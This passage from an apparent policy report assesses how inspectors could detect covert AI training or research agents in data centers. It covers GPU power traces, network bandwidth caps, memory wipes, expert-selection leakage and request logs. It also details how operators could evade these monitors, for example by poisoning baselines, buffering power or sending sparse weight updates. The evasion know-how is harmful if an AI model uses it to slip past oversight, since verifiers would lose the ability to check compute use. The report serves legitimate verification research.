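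The researchers set the threshold so that the rule caused no false alarms on their ordinary traces. When they set it using only some of those traces and tested it on the rest, the rule did cause false alarms, which added 2.5 percentage points to the false alarm rate of one version of the detector. They did not test an operator who knows the rule and tries to hide the dip, and they say their four disguises do not fully evaluate what an adversary could do.

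LoRA also limits the operator, since it adapts an existing model and can't adjust all the weights freely. An agent comparing ways to train a small model from scratch would have little use for it, though one studying how to fine-tune a finished model might use it anyway.

### Tests with more realistic inference

Unlike a commercial service, the inference runs in these experiments processed batches of 512-token prompts one after another and never generated an answer, so their traces contain prefill but no decode. This keeps the comparison clean, because training and inference differed only in the backward pass and the update. But the detector was never tested on a chip that was processing one user's prompt while generating another's answer, or on an agent's workload. Decode might even trigger the dip rule, because it is limited mainly by memory speed, like the optimizer update, and a short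 stretch of it between two long prompts could produce a similar dip.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded prefill, decode, idle time, and both ordinary and hidden training, using the same type of chip and probe. Kimpson then ran both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on the new recordings. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but flagged 100% of the permitted prefill as training. The version trained only on ordinary traces flagged 2.4% of the prefill, but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. Kimpson's model was much smaller, with 168 million weights, and the recording equipment was set up differently, which may explain some of the errors. A verifier would still face such differences in practice, and neither version gave a warning that it had stopped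 working properly.

Kimpson also tried a method that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the work that the operator has declared, and a program flags anything that looks different. It raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive five-second windows. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle and only about half an hour was decode. Even at that rate, a data center with 5,000 chips would have about 570 false alarms an hour.

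The check depends on recordings of declared work. When those recordings came from a single day, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of decode on other days, so the verifier needs to record several sessions. The operator also controls the chip while the verifier records it. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the check learns to accept training. In one test, one of the covert runs was hidden entirely when about 5% of the windows used to set the alarm threshold contained training, and the check gave no sign of a fault. The verifier would have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to see if the alarm still works.

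An alarm from this check means that the work was undeclared, not necessarily that it was training. The check could therefore flag automated research if the verifier recorded only customer service and treated everything else as suspect. But a company that sells access to agents would declare customer agents too, and the recordings would have to include their long prompts and irregular pauses. A research agent using the same model would then fall within the permitted range. Every additional kind of work the operator declares widens this range, and Kimpson tested only one model on one chip.

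### What power shows about inference

Prefill draws more power than decode on at least some chips. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared the two on several makes of chip running an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Prefill drew 75–100% of the rated power on all of them. Decode drew 50–60% on NVIDIA's A100 and H100, so the power draw of a chip rated at 700 watts would drop from at least 525 watts during prefill to 350–420 watts during decode. The gap was smaller on chips from AMD and SambaNova, where decode drew 75–80%, and there was no gap on Cerebras's chip. *AIMeter* (2025) found that power draw on an A800, another NVIDIA chip, peaked nearly 90 watts higher during prefill than during decode and fluctuated more.

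Both studies paused the chip between the two phases, but a busy server overlaps them. An inspector might still estimate roughly how the work divides between prefill and decode. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that longer prompts raise prefill's share of the energy and larger batches raise decode's. Agents tend to have long prompts, but so does a chatbot that summarizes contracts for a law firm. An agent's prompts may also need little prefill, because most of the text is already in the KV cache.

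Agents are easier to recognize by their pauses, provided nothing else is running on the same chips. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one agent 50 software-repair tasks on a server with two NVIDIA chips. Together the chips drew about 800 watts while the model was generating text and about 150 watts while the agent's commands ran on ordinary processors. When the server handled chat requests instead, the chips drew 662 watts at one request per second and leveled off near 800 watts at four. Average power barely distinguished the two uses, since the whole server averaged 1,406 watts with the agent and 1,375 watts, about 2% less, with the heaviest chat load.

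An AI company would rarely reserve two chips for one agent. On a shared server, other users' requests fill the pauses between an agent's requests. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) notes that an agent's requests reach the server as standard model calls. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a few chat requests per second were enough to keep the chips near their maximum power draw, so a server shared by many agents would probably show the same steady draw.

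Even clear pauses would be weak evidence of a workload's purpose, since customer agents and research agents both stop to run tests. None of these studies compared the two kinds of agent.

### Chip, rack or building

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe goes inside the server. A verifier could also measure the power entering a rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) or the whole building.

| Where the verifier measures | What the reading covers | What it loses | Access required |
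|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's power cable | One chip | Current that reaches the chip through its slot | Opening servers to fit one probe per chip |
| Rack's supply | Dozens of chips, with their processors and fans | Which chip did what, and most of the fast ripple | Entering the hall to fit one meter per rack |
| Building's supply | All computing, plus cooling and other equipment | Jobs too small or irregular to stand out | A meter on the incoming supply |

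*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center where each server has four H100s and a typical rack holds 8 to 12 servers, or 32 to 48 chips. Adding up the chips' power smooths out their independent variations. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts at random, the total varies by only about 10 kilowatts, because random variation grows with the square root of the number of chips. The total would vary by a megawatt if the chips all rose and fell together.

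When chips train one large model together, their power draw rises and falls in step because they all calculate and then all pause to exchange results. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a training job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while communicating. Inference servers aren't synchronized in this way. If thousands of agents paused at different moments, their combined load would be nearly constant, whatever they were working on.

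*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this common rhythm, which repeats about once a second, and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. On five-minute stretches of simulated power data, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of stretches without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per training step often defeated the detector. The most effective form escaped a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, but in a small-scale experiment it needed 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard. No one has yet tried the detector on measurements from a real data center.

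The simulation also shows why a building meter would miss most of the experiments that research agents run. One large job, either training or inference, uses 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that a large inference job running alongside these eight small jobs would normally pass. If the small jobs were research agents' experiments, the detector would be working as intended when it raised no alarm.

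Some inference also has a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers used only for prefill, or for large batches of prompts with no user waiting, might look like training. Testing a new model on thousands of questions, a normal part of AI research, is batch work, but so is a customer's overnight job to classify a million documents. An alarm would give the inspector a reason to ask about the job but wouldn't show which of the two it was.

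Energy storage can hide the rhythm altogether. Batteries or capacitors between the chips and the meter can supply extra power while the chips calculate and recharge while they communicate. Data centers have a legitimate reason to install them, because sudden swings in demand can damage equipment on the power grid. EasyRider, a prototype power supply for racks, spread a sudden 80% drop in demand over at least 30 seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a related prototype by the same group that handles 10 kilowatts with $3,500 worth of parts and requires no change to the training software. At the same cost per kilowatt, the parts for a 100-kilowatt rack would cost about $35,000, far less than its chips.

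The verifier can respond by measuring between the storage and the chips, or by metering the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, the verifier needs access to the rack. A probe on the chip's cable avoids this problem, but the chip's own power smoothing may still hide the optimizer dip. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), some chips can limit how fast their power draw changes and keep it above a set minimum. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether the dip is still visible with such smoothing switched on.

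A power meter might also help check how much computing took place, but only loosely. In their separate study of an A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could go unnoticed if the verifier knew only the chip's total energy use and the number format of the declared work. The upper limit was 116% of what the chip could do in that format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, they hid 41%. Repeating the declared work on the verifier's own chips would lower the limit to about 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the original chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish. The lowest limit, 5.9%, requires further assumptions about the hidden work. All these limits apply to undeclared work, so they would not help detect research agents whose inference the operator had declared as customer service.

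For an agreement on automated research, the best place to measure power depends on what each part of the data center may be used for. If a hall may run only inference, any training there is a violation. A building meter would not register an experiment on a single chip. Probes on a random sample of chips might detect it, but they would require opening servers and, Gargiulo and Kulp expect, keeping inspectors on site. In a hall where training is allowed, the same probes would add little.

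## Reading network traffic and memory use

In a hall reserved for inference, a verifier could also limit how fast the servers exchange data. Chips that train a large model together have to share enormous amounts of data, while chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text. Limiting the speed of the cables between servers could therefore obstruct a large training run without anyone opening a server or reading what the chips process.

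### What each cable carries

Operators connect AI chips in groups called nodes, such as a server with eight chips or a rack with 72. Very fast links join the chips within a node, and slower cables connect the node to other nodes and the outside world. A large model fills the memory of many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token in both training and inference. Most of this traffic can stay inside the node, so workloads are easier to tell apart by the traffic between nodes.

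In the simplest form of large-scale training, each node holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The backward pass on each node produces a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each weight. The nodes then exchange and average their gradients. Serving customers does not require this exchange, because each copy of the model answers its own prompts.

Reinforcement learning adds its own traffic. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two flows between the chips that produce rollouts and the chips that train on them. The rollouts and their scores travel to the training chips, and updated weights travel back. The weights usually take up much more bandwidth than the rollouts.

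*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the network traffic from training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes, which a node has to both send and receive at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the node transfers about 270 billion bytes a second. For inference, the paper assumes a node of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the node transfers 1.4 million bytes a second.

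| Work on the node | Data coming in | Data going out | Approximate volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Gradients | Gradients | 10<sup>11</sup> bytes a second |
| Customer chat and customer agents | Prompts, results of commands | Answers, commands | 10<sup>6</sup> bytes a second |
| Research agents | Prompts, results of commands | Answers, commands | 10<sup>6</sup> bytes a second |
| Rollouts | Prompts, new weights | Answers for scoring | 10<sup>6</sup> bytes a second, plus up to 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes for each new set of weights |

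Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation in 2024 for a model with 405 billion weights on groups of 128 H100s. They estimated 131 gigabytes a second for gradients and 85 kilobytes a second for text, a ratio of about 1.5 million. The newer estimate gives a ratio of less than 200,000, mainly because it assumes that each chip processes about 30 times as many tokens. That gap is still wide enough for a verifier to set a limit that lets text through but not gradients.

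### A trial on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested such a limit on two nodes with two A100s each, in a project that Scher supervised. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a smaller model with a different architecture across both nodes. Traffic between the nodes averaged 2–3 gigabytes a second. When a 70-billion-weight Llama model answered text prompts instead, traffic was around 10 kilobytes a second.

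They also tested images and video, since these contain far more data than text. An image service handling one request every two seconds peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. Video needed less bandwidth, because the chips took so long to compute each five-second clip that they seldom had one to send.

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second between nodes. If the network is the only bottleneck, training that normally exchanges 2 gigabytes a second would take about 2,000 times as long. A verifier could instead monitor traffic and raise an alert when it stayed above 1 megabyte a second or exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so brief bursts might not trigger the first alert, but the hourly total would still include them.

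The proposed limit suits the paper's small cluster better than a commercial one. By the paper's arithmetic, a 72-chip node would exceed 1 megabyte a second with text alone. A verifier would need to set each node's limit according to its size and declared work, with a higher limit for an image service than for a chat service.

Loading a model also exceeds the limit. Scher and Thiergart suggest an even lower limit of 125 kilobytes a second, at which loading the 405-billion-weight model would take about 75 days. They propose a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading weights through a server that the verifier trusts and that could check the weights first.

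The test cluster lacked NVLink within nodes and InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI data centers, between them. The tests also left out KV caching, which could matter a good deal because some services run prefill on one node and decode on another, and send the KV cache between them. If the cache takes 30 kilobytes per token, a node processing 720,000 tokens a second would send about 22 gigabytes a second, much closer to the traffic from training than to the traffic from sending text. The operator could keep both phases on one node, but might have to redesign its service.

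The trial also did not test whether a dishonest operator could fool the monitor. The monitor was software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in special networking equipment, which inspectors could check in person and watch with cameras. They also consider enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage to block hidden radio links, since a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training.

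### Training with less communication

Developers have good commercial reasons to reduce the traffic that training needs, because less traffic would let them combine chips in distant data centers. One method, DiLoCo, has each node train its own copy of the model for many steps before the nodes average their accumulated changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150–200 megabytes a second, which the alerts easily caught.

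This was a basic version of DiLoCo that sent its updates uncompressed. Scher and Thiergart cite research in which exchanging updates 100 times less often did little harm, and other research that compressed each update more than 100-fold. They estimate that combining the two might reduce communication 10,000-fold, so training the 405-billion-weight model would need 13.1 megabytes a second per node. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, training would take about 13 times as long, and with their limit of 125 kilobytes a second, it would take about 105 times as long. The estimate is rough because it multiplies results from small models by results from fine-tuning.

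The limit restricts smaller models less, because the size of an update grows with the number of weights. An uncompressed update for an 8-billion-weight model is 16 gigabytes and would take four and a half hours to send at 1 megabyte a second. After 100-fold compression, it would take less than three minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compressed updates, and their alerts might miss them.

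Another approach, pipeline parallelism, gives each node a few layers of the model. The nodes pass along the intermediate results for each token, so the traffic depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 125-kilobyte limit would allow only 12.5 tokens a second through a model designed to keep this traffic low. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise that to 1,250, but the original training of the 405-billion-weight model processed about 2.6 million tokens a second. On present evidence, a strict limit would seriously hinder training of the largest models, though researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between nodes.

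### Research agents under the same limit

A limit on network traffic that stops large training runs would not affect the reasoning of research agents. Suppose the agent testing a learning-rate schedule has built up a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Even if the agent software resends the whole conversation at each step, it sends only 200 kilobytes each time, the same as a customer agent with an equally long conversation. Traffic to and from the experiment cluster is also light, because the agent submits a script of a few kilobytes and gets back a table of measurements.

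The experiments would mostly escape detection too, as long as each one fits inside a node. A node of 128 H100s could run the training in the original transformer paper in about 13 minutes at the 40% utilization assumed earlier, without having to send any gradients outside the node. A company with a hundred nodes could run a hundred such experiments at once and send only the results between nodes.

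The limit would hinder the company when it wanted to combine those nodes to test a promising idea at scale. If experiments kept growing at the rate Barnett found, the median innovation would outgrow most nodes by 2028. The verifier could also require smaller nodes, but this would soon interfere with serving customers. Scher and Thiergart point out that the 405-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s.

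### Rollouts and the arrival of new weights

Reinforcement learning is harder to limit than ordinary training because so much of it is inference. A developer could produce rollouts on monitored chips and calculate the weight updates on a smaller, undeclared cluster. Hu and colleagues report that producing the rollouts is often the slowest part, so the monitored chips could be doing most of the computation.

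The inspector's best clue is that the inference chips keep receiving new weights. In reinforcement learning, rollouts are most useful for training when they come from a recent version of the model, so the developer has to send the latest weights to the inference chips, often after every few training steps. Many nodes need the same update at about the same time. A customer service needs new weights only when the company releases a new version, restarts a server or moves a model to other chips. Encrypting the traffic would hide its content but not its volume or timing.

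A bandwidth limit makes full weight updates slow. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. At 10 megabytes a second, a generous limit for a node that serves text, one update would take about 28 hours, or more than two days at two bytes per weight. Developers could not send full updates every few minutes under this limit.

But they can avoid sending weights that have not changed. Hu and colleagues compared successive versions of a 30-billion-weight model during five kinds of reinforcement learning, one of them for agents. On average, more than 99.3% of the weights sent to the inference chips were identical from one update to the next. The team then built a system that sends only the new values and their positions. With compression, it cut the data sent by a factor of 60 to 101 on models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, and the inference chips ended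 up with exactly the same weights as if every weight had been sent.

Few weights change in the inference copy because training and inference store weights with different precision. The training chips keep a precise copy, in which nearly every weight changes slightly at each step. The inference chips use a copy rounded to BF16, a two-byte number format. Miahi and Belilovsky explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in the rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 to alter the rounded copy. A typical reinforcement learning step changes it by around 0.000003, so it might take 26 steps in the same direction. Larger steps would make more changes visible, but they tend to make reinforcement learning unstable.

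A 100-fold reduction would shrink the two-terabyte update to 20 gigabytes, which would take 33 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. The developer could also send one update every eight steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite eight steps as a recommended maximum lag for rollouts, and found that more than 98% of weights were unchanged over that interval. Such an update might be twice as large and take a little over an hour to send. If each training step took 10 minutes, eight steps would take 80 minutes, so the update would arrive in time.

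For smaller models, the limit would hardly matter. Miahi and Belilovsky reduced the update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and showed that their method works over the public internet. Sending that update at 1 megabyte a second would take 140 seconds. Fourteen such updates an hour would stay just below the 2-gigabyte alert if little else crossed the cable. LoRA could also produce small updates, since the developer would send only the added weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their limit may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they tested neither.

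The verifier could set the limit close to the volume of text the node is supposed to handle. At 1.4 megabytes a second, the 20-gigabyte update would take four hours even if the node received no prompts. But a service that accepts images or video needs a higher limit on incoming data, which could let an operator disguise weights as ordinary input. The verifier could also permit only approved weights and use network taps to record traffic for later checks, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* propose.

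Frequent small weight updates can have innocent explanations. A company that hosts fine-tuned models for its customers may load a different set of LoRA weights every few minutes. An inspector who noticed this would need to check where the weights came from before concluding that the chips were producing rollouts.

Some rollouts require no new weights from outside the node. If the same chips alternate between rollouts and training, the weights may never cross a cable between nodes, though chip counters or power probes might detect the training. A developer could also generate many answers with a fixed model, then use the best ones to train another model elsewhere. The monitored chips would receive prompts and send text, just as they do for customers, so an inspector would see nothing suspicious in the network traffic, except perhaps in the timing of the requests.

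### Wiping the memory

A verifier could make covert updates harder by having the operator erase each node's memory from time to time and reload only approved weights. This would remove any updates received since the last wipe, along with any half-trained model. But proving that the memory is empty is difficult, because an operator could report a wipe and keep the data.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a test by the company Amodo Design. Its method resembles the memory test that Monfared and colleagues tried. The verifier sends a starting number, and the node uses it to calculate a huge set of further numbers that fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows the node about a millisecond to reply. The server's main processor could do about 40,900 of the required calculations in that time, so the company arranged the numbers so that recalculating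 any one of them would take at least 65,536. A node that had kept other data in that location could not answer in time.

The method involves a lot of extra calculation because the node has to discard the many numbers that would be too easy to recalculate. In some tests, it calculated about 2,000 numbers for each one it kept. An earlier version of the post left out part of this requirement, and samdorey has since corrected the results.

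Scaling up from tests on an H200 server, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk storage. Writing to a single 1-terabyte disk took an hour and 35 minutes because its write speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. Using several disks in parallel might help, and a data center could avoid the problem by keeping its disks outside the nodes. But all devices that can reach one another have to be wiped together, or the operator could move the data from one to another.

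A 43-minute wipe would use up about 3% of a node's time if done once a day, and about 42% if done after every hour of work. Neither figure includes the time to restart the machine and reload the model.

A daily wipe would prevent the full one-terabyte update from finishing, because it takes 28 hours to arrive at 10 megabytes a second. The 20-gigabyte update arrives in 33 minutes, but it contains only the latest changes, so after a wipe the developer would have to send every change since the approved version. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's weights between widely separated versions. For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, that means 100–600 gigabytes of new values, or roughly 3 to 17 hours of transfer after every wipe. Daily wipes could therefore slow covert reinforcement learning on very large models considerably,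 even if the developer used the best available compression.

Memory wipes would do less against small models. The operating system and drivers have to stay in memory during the wipe, and samdorey hopes to keep this unerased part below 1 gigabyte. A gigabyte could hold several of the 140-megabyte updates in Miahi and Belilovsky's example.

The wipes would barely disrupt research agents, because an agent's code, notes and results are on ordinary servers and the wipes would remove only the model's weights and the KV cache. After the operator reloaded the approved weights, the agent software could resend the conversation and continue, as a customer's agent would.

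### What memory access reveals

Total memory use is a poor guide to the workload. Training often needs around 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, the gradient and the optimizer's running averages, while inference can run with two. But inference servers commonly fill the remaining memory with KV cache to serve as many users as possible, so memory can be nearly full in either case.

How the chip uses the memory is more informative. During inference, the chip writes mainly to the KV cache, while training also rewrites the weights. An instrument that recorded which parts of memory the chip wrote to could detect training, as well as the arrival of new weights on a server producing rollouts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* mentions proposals for small monitoring chips built into the memory system. But weight changes would not distinguish a research agent from a customer agent using the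 same model, because both would leave the weights unchanged.

Memory reads depend more on content in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of the many small neural networks, called experts, in each layer. A record of which experts the chip read from memory would therefore reveal something about the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) measured how much a model's expert selections reveal about its text in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and selects four of 32 experts in each layer for every token. Four experts can be chosen from 32 in 35,960 ways, so the selections carry about 15 bits of information per layer and at most 363 bits per token. The real amount is much lower because selections in different layers carry much of the same information, but identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088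 takes fewer than 18 bits.

They ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model and trained a second model to recover the text from the expert choices alone. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second model correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler version that considered one token at a time identified 63.1%. Replacing some of the expert choices with random ones reduced accuracy but did not prevent recovery.

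Nuriyev and Kulp gave their model a complete record of the expert choices in all 24 layers. An inspector would first have to obtain that record from a chip processing many users' tokens at once. Nuriyev and Kulp cite earlier work that inferred expert choices from chip performance counters, and they expect that power draw or electromagnetic signals might reveal them too. When experts are on different chips, the pattern of activity across the chips may be enough to reveal the choices. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test long conversations, a partial set of layers or a decoder trained on a different model.

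If an inspector could overcome these obstacles, the recovered text might well show that an agent was designing a training experiment, but it would also expose customers' medical questions, passwords and unpublished code. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should protect expert choices as carefully as the text, and suggest defenses such as adding dummy work or regularly rearranging the experts. These defenses would also deprive the inspector of the signal.

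The verifier could ask for less detail, such as how often the model used each expert over an hour. This would reveal much less about any one conversation, but Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether such totals could identify a topic. Developers commonly train these models to spread tokens fairly evenly across the experts, which would make the totals less distinctive. If only the full record can show that an agent is doing AI research, collecting that record protects privacy little better than letting the inspector read selected text under agreed rules.

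## Judging by token volumes and request patterns

A log of the timing and length of requests reveals much less about customers than a record of expert choices does. AI companies already keep such logs to bill customers and to plan how many chips they need. The verifier doesn't need the text of the prompts or answers. For each request, a log can give the time, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, how many prompt tokens were in the KV cache, and a random code for the session, or conversation, that the request belongs to.

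The operator's own software writes the log, so a dishonest operator could falsify it. A network tap could partly check the log by recording the size and timing of messages, even encrypted ones. A tap can't count cached tokens, but a quick answer to a very long prompt suggests that most of the prompt was already in the cache.

### How agents differ from chat

Until 2026 there was little public data on how agents use a model. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, note that older serving traces (records of real requests to a model) mostly cover human chat and short exchanges. They collected 4,265 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, from 43 developers over about eight months. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analyzed 11.7 million requests made over two weeks to a general-purpose agent platform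 at the Chinese company Ant Group. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View of KV Cache*, compared 15 workloads, including several kinds of chat and agent.

| Trace | Type of use | Requests per session (mean) | Input tokens per request (mean) | Share of input reusable from cache | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Chat | 2.3 | 1,400 | 74% | Chen and colleagues |
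| Qwen To-C | Chat | 1.9 | 2,300 | 59% | Chen and colleagues |
| BurstGPT | Chat | 4.2 | 1,000 | Not known | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen Code | Coding | 1.6 | 5,700 | Not given | Chen and colleagues |
| SWE-bench | Coding agents on test problems | 46.8 | 22,000 | 98% | Chen and colleagues |
| Open Deep Research | Agents researching questions on the web | 39.5 | 6,100 | 20% | Chen and colleagues |
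| TraceLab | Coding agents in daily use | 84 | 154,000 | 96% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Ant Group | Agents for coding, data analysis and office work | 12 | 70,000 (median) | 98% (median) | Zheng and colleagues |

The cache figures are not strictly comparable because Chen and colleagues calculated what a cache of unlimited size could have reused, while the last two rows show what real caches reused. Zheng and colleagues also cite a much larger study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which covered 760.5 million requests in 13.5 million sessions, or about 56 requests per session.

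Prompt length separates the two kinds of use most clearly. An agent's prompt usually carries the whole conversation so far, and the answer is often just the next command. In TraceLab, the median request took about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports about 355 input tokens per output token for coding agents, compared with single digits for chat. Tiwari, Peter and colleagues' *CacheWise* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with a ratio for coding agents about 21 times that for chat. An agent's prompts also lengthen steadily. When a prompt in TraceLab was longer than the one before it, the increase was typically about 1,800 tokens, so a tap between the agent software and the model server would record slowly growing messages.

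Agents make many requests because each command they run leads to another request. Tiwari and colleagues found that, in the median session, results from tools triggered 20 times as many requests as people did. But sessions vary widely. At Ant Group, half had no more than two requests, which looks like chat, while the busiest 5% produced 56% of all requests. An inspector looking for agents should therefore start with the sessions that have the most requests. Even a commercial coding service can have short sessions, though. Those in the Qwen Code trace average only 1.6 requests.

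Heavy cache reuse is typical of agents that keep adding to one conversation, but low reuse doesn't rule out an agent, because reuse depends on how the agent software arranges its prompts. Open Deep Research, an open-source program that answers questions by searching the web, splits each task among several subagents. It made about 40 requests per task but spread them over 33 conversations, so only 20% of the input was reusable. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports reuse of up to 99% in agents that only add to their prompts and 1% or less in agents that rebuild them at each step.

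The pause before a request can show whether a person or a program sent it. In TraceLab, half of agents' tool calls finished within 0.3 seconds and 90% within 13.6 seconds. People took a median of 1.4 minutes to reply, and 10% of their replies took more than 20 minutes. If requests in a session arrive every few seconds for an hour, a program is almost certainly sending them.

Parallel sessions are harder to interpret. Researchers might start a hundred agents at once to try variations on an idea, and a software company might do the same to review a hundred files. Either would produce a hundred sessions with similar opening prompts. Similar openings may not even indicate related work, since Chen and colleagues found that agents working on unrelated coding problems shared long stretches of text, 99% of which consisted of standard instructions and tool descriptions. Within a session, agents seldom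 do two things at once. At Ant Group, two requests that branched off from the same earlier one overlapped in time in only 0.2% of cases.

Daily and weekly cycles could reveal how much work runs without people. On weekday nights, requests at Ant Group fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, while the chips' power stayed at 80%, so a request log shows this rhythm much better than a power meter. Tasks that people started followed the working day, while tasks that software started, such as scheduled checks, made up 36% of the total and were spread more evenly over 24 hours. A company's research agents would reduce the nightly dip if they worked through the night, but so would customers' scheduled jobs or customers in other time zones. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples use of its models finely enough to reveal hourly patterns, and a verifier could ask other companies for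 similar data as a baseline.

Agents can also tolerate more delay than chat users, who notice if an answer takes ten seconds to begin. This difference shows up in a log only when a server is busy and the operator makes some requests wait. Delayed requests can also come from customers, since AI companies sell cheaper batch processing to those who can wait hours for results.

An inspector could probably use these features to separate ordinary chat from long-running agents, although none of these studies built a classifier to test this. Short agent tasks would be harder to recognize. An agreement on automated research would usually permit customer agents, so an inspector who found an agent would still need to determine whether it was doing research covered by the agreement.

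### Research agents and customers' coding agents

No published study appears to have tested whether request patterns can separate research agents from customer agents. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the broader problem of classifying computing workloads as open.

The closest thing to a comparison is a study by Chang and colleagues, which measured ten agent applications. One agent worked on machine-learning problems from the MLE-bench benchmark, and another repaired software. Repairs often took more than ten minutes, while the machine-learning tasks could take several hours. Experiments took up about 90% of the machine-learning agent's running time. Renting the isolated machines that ran them, which included AI chips, accounted for more than 99% of the estimated cost.

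These results suggest testing whether long gaps between requests are a sign of research. A research agent that launches a training run may send the model nothing for hours, then send a short table of results. Most software tests finish much sooner. But Chang and colleagues used different agent software for the two kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference, and they did not test whether the tasks could be told apart from the requests alone. Claude Code and Codex do similar work, yet in TraceLab the software had to summarize the conversation to save space in 18% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. A classifier trained on one program for research and another for coding might learn to recognize the programs rather than the tasks.

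Customers' sessions also contain long gaps. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions from a commercial coding agent and found that the median session was active for 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted one to ten minutes, but some lasted overnight. A two-hour gap might mean that the agent was waiting for a training run, a slow software build or a developer in a meeting. An inspector could rule out the meeting if the log recorded whether a tool or a person sent the next message, but that record would not distinguish a training run from a build.

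Much of a research agent's work involves no such wait anyway. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes these systems as inheriting the tools that software-engineering agents use to read files, edit code and run commands. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found that agents mostly read and explore early in a task, then shift to running and writing code. An agent investigating a learning-rate schedule would plausibly follow the same sequence as one investigating a fault in a checkout page.

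Some customers do AI research, and some of the best data on coding agents comes from them. Zhu and colleagues study how to run language models efficiently, and their trace records their own daily research with Claude Code and Codex. Tiwari and colleagues collected their trace from researchers in their own laboratory. Many of these sessions might count as AI research, depending on how an agreement defined it. A verifier who trained a classifier on them as examples of permitted customer work could teach it to classify AI research as permitted.

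*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of seven programs for running AI agents, provides a smaller example of one such customer. It reports usage for the Claude Code sessions that helped to build the experiments and analyze the results. Over eight days, the work took two sessions of 2,222 and 1,388 turns, with 97.1% of the input coming from the cache, close to the 96% in TraceLab and the 98% at Ant Group. Either session would rank among the longest 1% in TraceLab. That length might suggest research, but a developer who spent six days rewriting a large program could easily produce a session just as long.

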